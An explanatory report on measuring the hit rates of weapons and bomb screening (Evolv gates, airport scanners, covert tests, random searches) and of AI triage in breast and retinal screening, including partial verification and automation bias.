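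A second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, by the security equipment trade publication IPVM, recounts that Evolv told investors it had scored 2.84 out of 3. Evolv also called the testers "fully independent", but IPVM had found through a records request that Evolv paid for the report and edited its drafts. One finding dropped from the report was that the gates detected only 53% of knives. The FTC alleged that Evolv also helped to design the test.

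The case ended quickly because the two sides had already agreed to settle. A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024, and its text is in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposed no fine. It bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without competent and reliable evidence.

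Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The offer covered contracts from April 2022 to June 2023 but excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more gates, or added gates after more than 45 days of use. According to Blad, Evolv later reported that five of the 65 districts that received the offer accepted it.

The small number of cancellations suggests that most of these customers were content to keep the gates, but it isn't evidence of a high hit rate. A school can't see the weapons its gate misses, and cancelling ended future payments without refunding past ones.

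In response to doubts about its evidence, Evolv cites tests of its gates by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025, the National Safe Skies Alliance in 2024 and Metrix NDT, a firm it commissioned. Authorised bodies can request the first two reports, and customers can see the third under a confidentiality agreement, but the public can't check any of them. Evolv's marketing has become more careful, though. The company says in its 2026 product sheet that Express distinguishes weapons from "many" common items, and warns in a footnote to its school brochure that detection and false alarm rates vary with the setting.

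Evolv seems to have kept growing despite the case. The FTC counted over 800 schools with Evolv gates in 2024, and the company now claims more than 1,500 school buildings. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Georgia's House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require weapons detection in every public school, using either the new systems or traditional metal detectors.

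### Guns found and guns missed

An Evolv gate flagged a loaded handgun in a backpack at a Georgia middle school (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Student arrested with gun at Lilburn Middle School*). In November 2026 another led to charges against a Texas student, as KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reported. These cases show that the gates can work at real entrances, but not how many other guns came in.

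A miss usually becomes public only by luck or after someone uses the weapon. In October 2026 a parent warned staff at Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan that a student might have a gun. Police took a 16-year-old out of class and searched his backpack twice without success before finding a loaded firearm in it, according to WMUK's *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm* (2026). None of the reports names the maker of the school's detectors.

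The student told police that the detector had gone off that morning and that the search afterwards missed the gun. The district says that video shows no alarm, so nobody searched him. The superintendent, Darrin Slade, said he didn't know why the detector had missed the gun, but named the sensitivity setting as one possible cause and promised to raise it (FOX 17's *Parents Question Security After Loaded Gun Found at Kalamazoo Central*). Higher sensitivity could help if the detector failed, but would only give the searchers more alarms to deal with if the search failed. By the end of the month, FOX 17 reported, the district had raised the setting and was considering clear backpacks and X-ray machines.

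News reports like these can put an upper limit on a gate's hit rate but not a lower one. If a district's gates find four guns in a year and a fifth is discovered through a tip, the hit rate is at most 80%. If only one in five missed guns is ever discovered, the gates missed five, and the hit rate is 44%. Even a district that never hears of a miss could have a low hit rate.

Researchers can count missed threats in a controlled trial. *MIC* describes one for a different walk-through detector, which uses microwaves. In a blind test, 550 volunteers walked past it, 189 of them carrying a weapon or a mock explosive belt, and it detected 93% of these threats. About 13 of the 189 would have entered without being searched.

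## Covert tests, audits and the misses nobody counts

In the microwave trial, researchers could count the misses because they knew which volunteers were armed. Staff at an airport or school open only the bags that set off an alarm, so their records include the threats they found and the false alarms, but not the threats they missed.

Statisticians call this partial verification. Whether someone checks the machine's verdict depends on what the verdict was. Medical tests have the same problem, although a disease that a test missed often becomes apparent later.

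Partial verification can make a poor machine look better than a good one. The table compares two machines that each screen ten million bags containing 100 threats. Machine A is from the earlier example, and machine B is an invented one that rarely alarms. Searchers find every threat in the bags they open.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 900,066 | 200,028 |
| Threats found | 75 | 30 |
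| Alarms for each threat found | 12,001 | 6,668 |
| Known threats that the machine flagged | 75 of 75 | 30 of 30 |
| Threats that passed (not in the records) | 25 | 70 |

Machine B needs fewer searches, its alarms are more often right, and the records contain no threat that it missed. The only warning sign is that staff find fewer threats, which an airport could attribute to fewer people carrying them. With bombs there isn't even that sign, because both machines would normally find none.

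Real searchers also miss threats. If they found only 80% of those in alarmed bags, 15 of machine A's 75 hits would go into the records as false alarms.

An operator who views every image finds some of the threats the machine misses, because the operator can send a bag to be searched even if it set off no alarm. If the operator gives a verdict before seeing the machine's, an airport can also estimate how many threats both missed. Suppose the software flags 80 knives in a month, the operators flag 60, and 48 of these are the same knives. The operators caught 60% of the knives the software flagged, so they probably caught about 60% of all knives, which puts the total at 100. Together they found 92, so both missed about eight. If they tend to miss the same knives, the true number is higher. Operator-free screening and alarm-only viewing don't provide this information, so an airport that adopts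 either has to measure misses in some other way.

### Projected threats test the operator

Many airports already count operators' misses with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored pictures of threats into the images of real bags. The largest published check of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,199,838 projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years.

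The researchers first asked how many images are needed to distinguish a screener's skill from luck. They split each screener's results at random into two halves, correlated the two sets of hit rates across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times. This gives a reliability score between 0 and 1, which is the share of the differences between screeners that reflects skill rather than chance. A score of 0.7 is a common minimum for comparing groups, but decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8.

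Reliability rose with the number of images as an old formula from psychological testing predicts:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

where *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *r*₂ is that of a test *k* times as long. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so twice as many would give 0.82. By the last half-year it took 189 images to reach 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw in those six months.

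The scores became less informative once the average hit rate passed 90%, because most screeners were then near the top of the scale and their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the pictures. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem with cabin bags, where reliability never exceeded 0.58. Hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder images, reached 0.7 with one month of data.

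The second question was whether TIP scores predict how well screeners find real items. The airport had also run covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and 1,184 of these were suitable for comparison. The odds that a screener found the test item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the screener's TIP hit rate.

The covert tests were harder, though. Screeners found 79% of the real items, less than their TIP scores suggested. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners said that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. TIP is useful for ranking screeners and following trends, but a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

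This evidence is only about human operators, because the scanners in the study had no automated explosives detection. TIP can't measure anything if nobody views the images. If operators view only the images that trigger an alarm, TIP could still show how often they wrongly clear one, but not which threats the machine missed. An airport could feed the projected images to the detection software instead, but this wouldn't test the X-ray source or detectors, and software that had learned to spot traces of editing would score too high.

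### What covert tests can't separate

A covert test covers more of the checkpoint than TIP does, because the item is physical and a searcher has to find it. The best-known results are from the United States, where ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The screeners' hit rate was therefore 4%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

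The department's inspector general tested the checkpoints again and published a short summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017). It describes weaknesses in the screeners' performance and the equipment but gives no rates. In November 2017 Good Morning America reported that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time. A source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

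Covert tests of hold baggage screening again found faults in screeners, procedures and equipment, according to HSToday, and the details are again secret. GAO (2025) reported that guards at US federal buildings missed items such as blades and batons in about half of 27 covert tests in 2024. A sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate from about 30% to 70%.

The testers in 2015 were experts looking for weak points, whom a former head of the TSA called "super terrorists", so their result is not the chance that an ordinary weapon gets through. Screeners at the European airport found 79% of the test items, and the difficulty of the tests could explain much of the difference between the two results. For a gun in a bag at one of that airport's checkpoints, the statistical model of Buser and colleagues gives a hit rate of 82% in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. Quality-control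 staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, so hindsight may have widened this gap. A covert-test rate means little unless the tester also publishes how hard the tests were.

The American results are also little help in deciding whether to remove the operator, because the published figures don't separate the causes of failure. A test item can get through a checkpoint because the machine gave no alarm, because an operator cleared the image, or because a searcher opened the bag and didn't find it.

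Suppose a lane without an image operator stops 40 of 100 test items. The machine may have flagged 50 and the searchers found 80% of those, or the machine may have flagged 80 and the searchers found half. The airport needs better software in the first case and better searching in the second. Testers could distinguish the two cases by noting whether each item set off an alarm, which scanners can record. The classified reports may include this information, but the public summaries don't.

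The DHS inspector general had also tested an earlier generation of body scanners in 2011, when the TSA was only starting to replace image operators with software. In November 2015 testimony, the inspector general's office said those tests had found "significant vulnerabilities" too. Screening had serious weaknesses both before and after the change, but nothing public shows which arrangement missed more threats.

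GAO found in 2016 that the TSA neither required airport staff to act on the national recommendations from its own covert tests nor tracked whether they did. The TSA had hired a contractor to run independent tests because it needed more reliable results. The public version of GAO's 2019 report on the subject left out the results.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026), European governments must also run covert tests of passenger and cabin-bag screening at airports with more than two million passengers a year, but each national authority decides how often. Tests of hold-baggage screening are optional. That is an odd choice, because machines already pass most hold bags without anyone seeing the image, so a miss there is least likely to be discovered.

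### Searching bags that passed

The most direct remedy for partial verification is to open some of the bags that set off no alarm. If staff choose them at random and find no threats, they can calculate an upper limit on the share *p* of passed bags that contain one. The chance of finding none in *n* searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 searches without a find, an airport can be 95% confident that fewer than about one passed bag in 1,000 contains a threat.

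This assumes that searchers never overlook anything. If they find only 80% of threats, the limit is one in 800.

For bombs, a limit of one in 1,000 is too loose to be useful, because in the earlier example only one passed bag in 364,000 contained a threat. Confirming a rate that low would take about 1.1 million searches without a find, which at three minutes each is 30 years of work for one full-time searcher. Smaller samples would probably not expose even a machine that doesn't work at all. If it missed all 100 threats among the ten million bags, 3,000 random searches would still have a 97% chance of finding nothing.

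Knives are common enough for the method to work. Suppose a checkpoint screens 100,000 bags and passes 90,000 of them. Searchers find 400 knives in the alarmed bags, and three more when they open 3,000 of the passed bags at random. At that rate, the passed bags would have held about 90 knives, so the machine flagged 400 of an estimated 490, or 82%. These numbers are invented, but one knife in about 200 bags is close to the rate at which New York's subway gates found knives on riders.

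The estimate is rough because the three finds could easily have been one or eight by chance, so the true hit rate could be anywhere from 60% to 96%. With 30,000 searches and 30 finds, the range would narrow to 76–87%.

Three thousand searches take about 150 hours, which a large airport could spread over a month without much trouble. The extra work may be less than that, because national rules can already require staff to search a set percentage of bags by hand. A computer has to choose the bags, because a searcher who picks suspicious-looking ones will find too many knives and make the estimate too high. Staff also have to record what they find in the computer-chosen bags separately from what they find after an alarm.

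### Planting test items

An airport that wants to know the hit rate for rare threats has to supply the threats itself. It can put test items in bags, send them through the scanner and count the alarms. The number of trials it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the expected hit rate and *d* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a hit rate of 90%:

| Margin of error | Trials needed (about) |
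|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 35 |
| 5 percentage points | 138 |
| 3 percentage points | 384 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,457 |

384 trials are enough to estimate a 90% hit rate to between 87% and 93%. On a belt that carries 600 bags an hour, the trials would take under 40 minutes, plus the time to pack the bags. As in certification, the airport would need a separate set of trials for each type of item.

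The formula also assumes that each trial adds new information. Sending one knife in one bag through the scanner 384 times would show precisely how the machine handles that knife. The trials need many different knives and bags, with the bags packed the way passengers pack them.

Operator-free screening has an advantage in tests with planted items, because only the searchers still need to be tested covertly. Operators pay more attention when they know about a test, so testing them properly takes months and requires secrecy and actors. Software with fixed settings works the same way whether or not it is being tested, so staff can test it openly at night, when the lane is closed, and repeat the test as often as they like.

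Covert testing works well for guns and knives, which testers can handle safely. Testing with explosives is much harder. US officials told GAO that using live explosives at airports isn't feasible, and the TSA can't use simulants, harmless materials that imitate explosives, for these tests either.

### Machines that no longer meet the standard

Regulators mostly rely on a machine's certification because nobody can run a full explosives test at the airport. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) concluded that the TSA had no way of knowing whether US machines still met the certification standard after installation.

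The auditors' best evidence came from an experiment that followed the 2015 covert tests. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security took some trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in the laboratory that certifies new machines. Some units of each type no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One trace detector's hit rate was far below the minimum.

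TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and told GAO that they had since tightened maintenance controls. But the agency didn't retest machines after installing them, so it couldn't show that the new controls worked. Officials also said that other layers of security could stop a threat if one machine failed, which is reasonable as long as someone checks those layers.

The laboratory result shows that installed equipment can get worse at detection without anyone noticing, since a scanner that stops alarming on a particular explosive doesn't hold up the queue. It doesn't show that the large CT scanners and body scanners had deteriorated, because nobody sent those to a laboratory as they did the smaller trace detectors and bottle scanners.

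Staff calibrate the machines regularly. For a hold-baggage scanner, an officer sends through a test kit with items of various densities and checks that they appear correctly on the screen. In *Aviation Security*, testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, Sherman (2023) warned that a machine can pass this check even when its detection has got worse.

The software alarms only on materials whose density and effective atomic number fall within a set region. A worn part that slightly shifts the scanner's measurements could move the readings for an explosive from just inside that region to just outside it, while the blocks in the test kit still look right on the screen.

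The TSA accepted GAO's recommendations and wrote a policy in 2020 for reviewing machines after installation. A 2023 update calls for a review of each technology every two to three years. The reviews check the components that detection depends on, for example by testing whether a CT scanner's images still meet a national quality standard, but they don't measure the hit rate.

This is a sensible substitute, and much cheaper than moving scanners to a laboratory. If the image quality and software haven't changed since certification, the machine should detect the same threats at about the same rate. The check can't reveal a weakness the machine had from the start, and it doesn't cover new software or new threats.

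More than six years after the audit, GAO still listed the recommendation to put the reviews into practice as only partially addressed. In October 2023 it was still concerned about how little test data the reviews contained and about missing test plans for body scanners and CT scanners. In February 2026 the TSA told the auditors that it had run an image-quality test on installed body scanners and had a plan for measuring wear in CT scanners, and it promised to send the results.

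### New software, new luggage and new rules

A machine in perfect repair can still start to miss more threats because its software changes or people carry different things. Statisticians call this kind of gradual change "drift".

Suppose a software update cuts the alarm rate on harmless bags from 9% to 6%. The developer may have taught the software to recognise harmless objects better, in which case the hit rate can stay at 75%. Or the developer may only have raised the alarm threshold. Then, if the machine's *d*′ stays at 2.0, the hit rate falls to about 68%. The airport's records look the same either way, with fewer searches and shorter queues.

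Airports can tell the difference by sending the same planted items through before and after the update. For software that looks for guns and knives, they could also keep a library of old scans and run each new version on it, which takes no lane time. This would show which items the new version had stopped recognising, but not how well it detects items missing from the library.

Sometimes an agency instead gives up better detection because of its side effects. In 2016 the TSA put new software on a limited number of body scanners to counter a specific threat. After testing the software's effect on operations, the agency decided not to install it on the rest. GAO found no record of how officials had weighed the lost security against the trouble the software caused.

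An unchanged machine can become outdated as new threats emerge. GAO found that the TSA took two to seven years to turn a new detection standard into working equipment at airports. Upgrades also reach some lanes before others. In June 2019 the agency was updating 62% of its ordinary X-ray scanners for cabin bags because only one of its two manufacturers had a certified upgrade.

What passengers carry also changes with the season, fashion and the rules. An airport can see part of the effect in its alarm rate. A lane that screens 6,000 bags a day at a 9% alarm rate gives about 540 alarms, and chance rarely moves this by more than 45. A rise to 10% would mean 600 alarms, which would be noticeable within a day. This early warning is easy to get and a good reason to investigate. But the daily count would not change if the hit rate for bombs fell from 75% to 50%.

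A recent American case shows how a rule change can go beyond what the scanners can handle. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security relaxed a rule about what passengers must take off at the checkpoint. Its reasons included "lower wait times" and confidence in its technology (WTOP News, 2026). Covert testers then questioned whether the scanners could cope with the new rule. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

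The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025. By law the agency had 90 days to explain what it would do, but in March 2026 the inspector general had still received no answer. The homeland security secretary had told Congress that all the recommendations were already in place, but the inspector general wrote that there was no evidence of this. Covert testing had found a weakness that neither the certificate nor the daily records could have shown, but the people responsible for the scanners then couldn't read the finding.

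### Europe's new reporting rules

The European Commission is trying to collect such warnings more systematically. From 1 January 2028, everyone who works for an airport, airline or other organisation with security duties must report security "occurrences" to their employer. These include any event that may weaken security, and the discovery of a vulnerability. A security manager then decides which occurrences need further action. Those are classed as "incidents", and the organisation must report them to the authorities.

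An incident with a serious and immediate effect on security must be reported within 24 hours, and other serious incidents within 72 hours. The rest can go into a monthly report. Each country will keep a database and send the Commission annual statistics six months after the year ends, so the first full set is due in mid-2029. The Commission will share its main conclusions with governments and an industry advisory group, but the rules don't require it to publish them.

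The reporting system should record some misses. If a passenger finds a forgotten knife in a bag after the checkpoint and hands it in, or the crew finds one on board, staff will have to report it. The standard categories include the discovery of a prohibited item and a "deficiency" in checkpoint screening. A failed covert test also seems to fit the definition of an occurrence, since it exposes a vulnerability.

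Every deadline in the new rules starts when somebody reports an incident. If a scanner misses a knife and nobody finds it later, no deadline starts and no database records the miss. The official count will therefore include only the misses that people notice, and it will depend partly on how hard they look. An airport that starts randomly searching bags that its scanners have cleared will report more incidents than a neighbour that doesn't, even if its scanners are better.

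The reporting form could also be more useful for judging machines. It has fields for the time, the place, a description and the area of security affected, but none for the scanner model, the software version or whether the machine gave an alarm. Unless staff add these details to the description, analysts can't tell whether several misses at different airports came from the same update.

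## Medical screening, where missed cases can be counted

Partial verification is less of a problem in breast screening than in airport screening, because a woman whose cancer was missed will often develop symptoms or return for her next screening, and doctors then diagnose it.

Breast screening otherwise resembles bag screening. A radiologist reads mammograms (breast X-rays), nearly all of them normal, and decides whether to recall each woman for more tests. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every exam, which finds more cancers but doubles the work, and many are short of radiologists. Researchers have therefore tested software that passes low-risk exams without anyone looking at them. Radiologists read the rest and may clear them, so this is alarm-only viewing.

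### Two readings for each of 31,301 women

Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a trial of this arrangement in Córdoba, Spain, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the design and results. The hospital assessed every woman's images in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read them without software. In the other, a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1–7 counted as normal and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

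| | Standard double reading | Software strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings (two per exam) | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The reading workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%. But the recall rate rose by 14.8%, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of no more than 5%, so the strategy failed that test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that it passed. The software strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the ordinary ones.

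Together the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the software strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the software had labelled 11 as low-risk. In everyday use nobody would have looked at those 11 exams, and the cancers would have gone unnoticed until the women developed symptoms or had their next screening. The study caught them because two radiologists were also reading the same images for comparison. Radiologists using the software read the exams with the other 13 cancers but wrongly cleared them.

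In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, the software's maker, compares the 11 cancers with the 54 that standard reading missed. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the software strategy.

These counts also fit the combination rules for alarm-only viewing. The software flagged 241 of the 252 known cancers (96%), and the radiologists upheld 228 of those 241 alarms (95%), so alarm-only viewing found 90% of the cancers, compared with 79% for standard reading. The Swiss airport screeners upheld only about half of the true alarms on bombs inside electronic devices, which is why alarm-only viewing did so badly in the calculation for airports.

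Alarm-only viewing still found 13 fewer cancers than the software flagged. Recalling every woman with a score of 8–10 would have caught those 13, but it would have raised the share of women recalled from 5.5% to 36%.

Nine of the 11 cancers among unread exams were in women who had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers, much as a CT scanner images a bag. That is about one per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams, compared with one per 5,000 for ordinary mammograms. The software may be worse at reading layered images, or radiologists may detect more cancers in them and so have exposed more of the software's misses. There are too few cases to tell.

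The design can't count cancers that both strategies missed, so these figures leave them out. If the two strategies had missed cancers independently, we would expect only about seven of these, but Norwegian data suggest that this estimate is too low.

### A million exams from Norway

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a different program on old images that two radiologists had already read. The researchers knew which women the radiologists had correctly recalled (5,977 cancers) and which had an interval cancer, diagnosed after a negative screening but before the next was due (1,812 cancers). They could then work out what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the program scored lowest.

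| Share of exams left unread | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Unread exams per cancer lost, within each added group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 | 24,200 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 | 2,400 |
| Lowest 80% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 | 460 |

The last column treats each step separately. For example, going from 50% to 70% spares radiologists another 203,000 exams and misses another 86 cancers. Two radiologists found one cancer in every 24,200 exams in the lowest half, compared with one in every 460 just below the 90% mark. So most of the benefit of a second look comes from exams the software only narrowly passes. An airport that can't have operators view every image could have them view those of the bags that come closest to setting off an alarm.

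The Norwegian data also show how often radiologists and software miss the same cancers. With 70% of exams left unread, the software would have cleared 732 of the 7,789 cancers. Radiologists found 77% of all the cancers, so they would have found about 560 of those 732 if their errors had been independent of the software's, but they found 107. The formula for shared blind spots gives a correlation of 0.47, which removes four fifths of the benefit expected from a second look.

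Part of this overlap has no counterpart in security. Some interval cancers are too small to see at the time of screening, or not there yet, so radiologists and software will both "miss" them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that 17% of the cancers had been visible and missed, while 41% of the exams had looked normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists had potentially missed 31% of 119 interval cancers. A bomb is already in the bag when the bag is scanned, so the correlation between human and software misses may well be lower in bag screening.

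Both radiologists had given at least a middling suspicion score to 12 of the 107 cancers that the software would have passed, so people and software do not always miss the same cancers.

### From two readers to one, and from one to none

Most other breast screening trials have kept a person on every exam. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned each woman to software-supported or standard reading, and low-risk exams in the software group had one radiologist instead of two. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because every woman in Córdoba had both readings and doctors followed up whatever either one found. The MASAI researchers said their results didn't support replacing health professionals, according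 to AJMC (2026).

The British GEMINI study also kept at least one human reader for every exam in its main arrangement. It found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% less reading (Bahl 2026, *Breast Imaging in Focus*).

The ScreenTrustCAD study of 55,581 women in Stockholm also compared software as the only reader with two radiologists. AuntMinnie reported that the software did about as well as the radiologists.

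Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled the evidence published up to the end of 2025, before the Córdoba results came out. Across nine studies, software alone had a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 8%, close to the 75% and 9% of the simulated bag scanner. They concluded that the evidence supports using software as a second reader or to sort exams, but not to replace the radiologist.

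These trials may not carry over to airports, because a hospital that goes from two readers to one still has somebody looking at every image. An airport lane has only one operator, so removing that operator leaves nobody looking. The Córdoba trial is closer to the airport's choice, but it compared having no reader with having two, not one.

Scotland has gone from human readers to none in routine care for a different disease, the retinal damage that diabetes can cause. In 2012 it introduced software that reads all the retinal photographs from its screening programme, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) had earlier tested such software on 33,535 patients whom human graders had already assessed. The software would have passed 12,185 of them (36.3%) without a human grader.

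The patients the software cleared included 127 whom the graders had marked for an early return or further examination. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed these cases. At least five of the seven agreed with the graders in 37 cases. At most two did in another 63, so the software's decision stood. The other 27 remained undecided. The software therefore wrongly cleared at least 37 patients, or about one in 330 of those it cleared. It flagged all 193 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

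The audit didn't look for patients whom the human graders had missed, so it counted only the software's errors. An airport trial would have the same flaw if it compared the software's decisions with the operators' but never searched the bags that both had passed.

### When the software misses a cancer

Automation bias may affect radiologists too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 exams without software and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark.

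The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about ten of them alone, but only five or six when using software that had marked nothing.

Unlike in the Swiss experiments, the same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the drop.

Reliance on the software may not be the only cause. All the readers worked without software first. In the second round, they also recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, 61% instead of 79%. If they had simply been following the software, they should have recalled more. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, or the low suspicion scores beside some of the marks may have reassured them. The eye-tracking results suggest that the readers searched less, but the change was small, from 0.47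 to 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers that the software missed.

The 71% is probably higher than it would be in daily work, because two thirds of the exams in the test showed cancer. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience with the software. More practice could make them either warier or more trusting.

Both sides of the argument about image operators can use this result. Suppose software finds 75 of 100 cancers. A reader who finds 71% of the rest adds about 18, while one who finds 39% adds about 10. Those who want to remove the operator can argue that a person who sees the software's output contributes much less than their skill suggests, yet still costs a full salary. Those who want to keep the operator can reply that the skill is still there and the problem is showing them the output first.

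The second argument suggests that people should judge the image before they see the software's result. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. In one of Norway's two current trials, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, radiologists see the software's result only if somebody finds something suspicious and colleagues meet to discuss it. In the other, radiologists see the result from the start. Comparing the two trials may eventually provide some evidence on which approach is better, although they also differ in how many exams get a second reader.

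Hiding the software's verdict has a drawback, because its marks can also help. Pesapane points to a study, published a week after the eye-tracking one, in which software brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. At an airport, operators could judge the image first and see any alarm afterwards. If alarms led directly to a search, operators would hardly need to see them.

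### From the clinic to the checkpoint

An airport could copy the Córdoba design for guns and knives. Before letting software clear bags without an operator, it could have operators view all the images for a few months without seeing the software's verdicts, and search every bag that either the operators or the software flagged. The airport would then know how many weapons the software missed but the operators caught.

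This wouldn't work for bombs, partly because they are too rare. The women screened in Córdoba had about eight known cancers per 1,000, some 800 times the rate of threats in the ten-million-bag example. Bag screening also has no follow-up that would later reveal what both had missed.

The rarity of a target also affects how well people search for it. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that removing half of the exams as normal would double the share of cancers among the rest, which could affect how often readers miss them. In Córdoba the share rose from 0.8% to 2.1%, far above the share of threats among alarmed bags at an airport.

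The Córdoba software was also set to be far more sensitive than the simulated bag scanner. It flagged 36% of healthy women, while the scanner flagged 9% of harmless bags. If the scanner kept its *d*′ of 2.0 but flagged 36% of harmless bags, it would flag about 95% of bombs instead of 75%. No airport could search that many bags, but operators could view the flagged images and skip nearly two thirds of the total. One operator could then cover two or three lanes instead of nine. If operators upheld only 58% of true alarms, as the Swiss screeners did with electronics outside bags, the lane would still catch only 55 bombs in 100.

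The biggest difference from security screening is that attackers adapt to the detector and cancer doesn't. The 11 women whose cancers the software missed were unlucky, and next year's patients will probably fare about the same, so the average detection rate is a reasonable forecast. A strategy that finds 15% more cancers is a clear gain for patients as a group, but an equal rise in an airport's average detection rate might not make the airport safer.

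Medicine has been more cautious than aviation security about leaving images unread. European aviation rules already let certified software clear a cabin bag without anyone viewing its image. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers using Transpara to leave images unread. Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues, who tested software for the Basque health service, interpret the EU's AI Act as forbidding software to act as the only reader in *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial*.

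Elías-Cabot and colleagues want extra safeguards before any hospital adopts their strategy, including automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Ciurescu and colleagues say accuracy varied so much between studies that each screening programme should test the software on its own patients first. If results from one hospital don't reliably apply to another, an airport has even more reason to test its screening software on its own passengers' bags.
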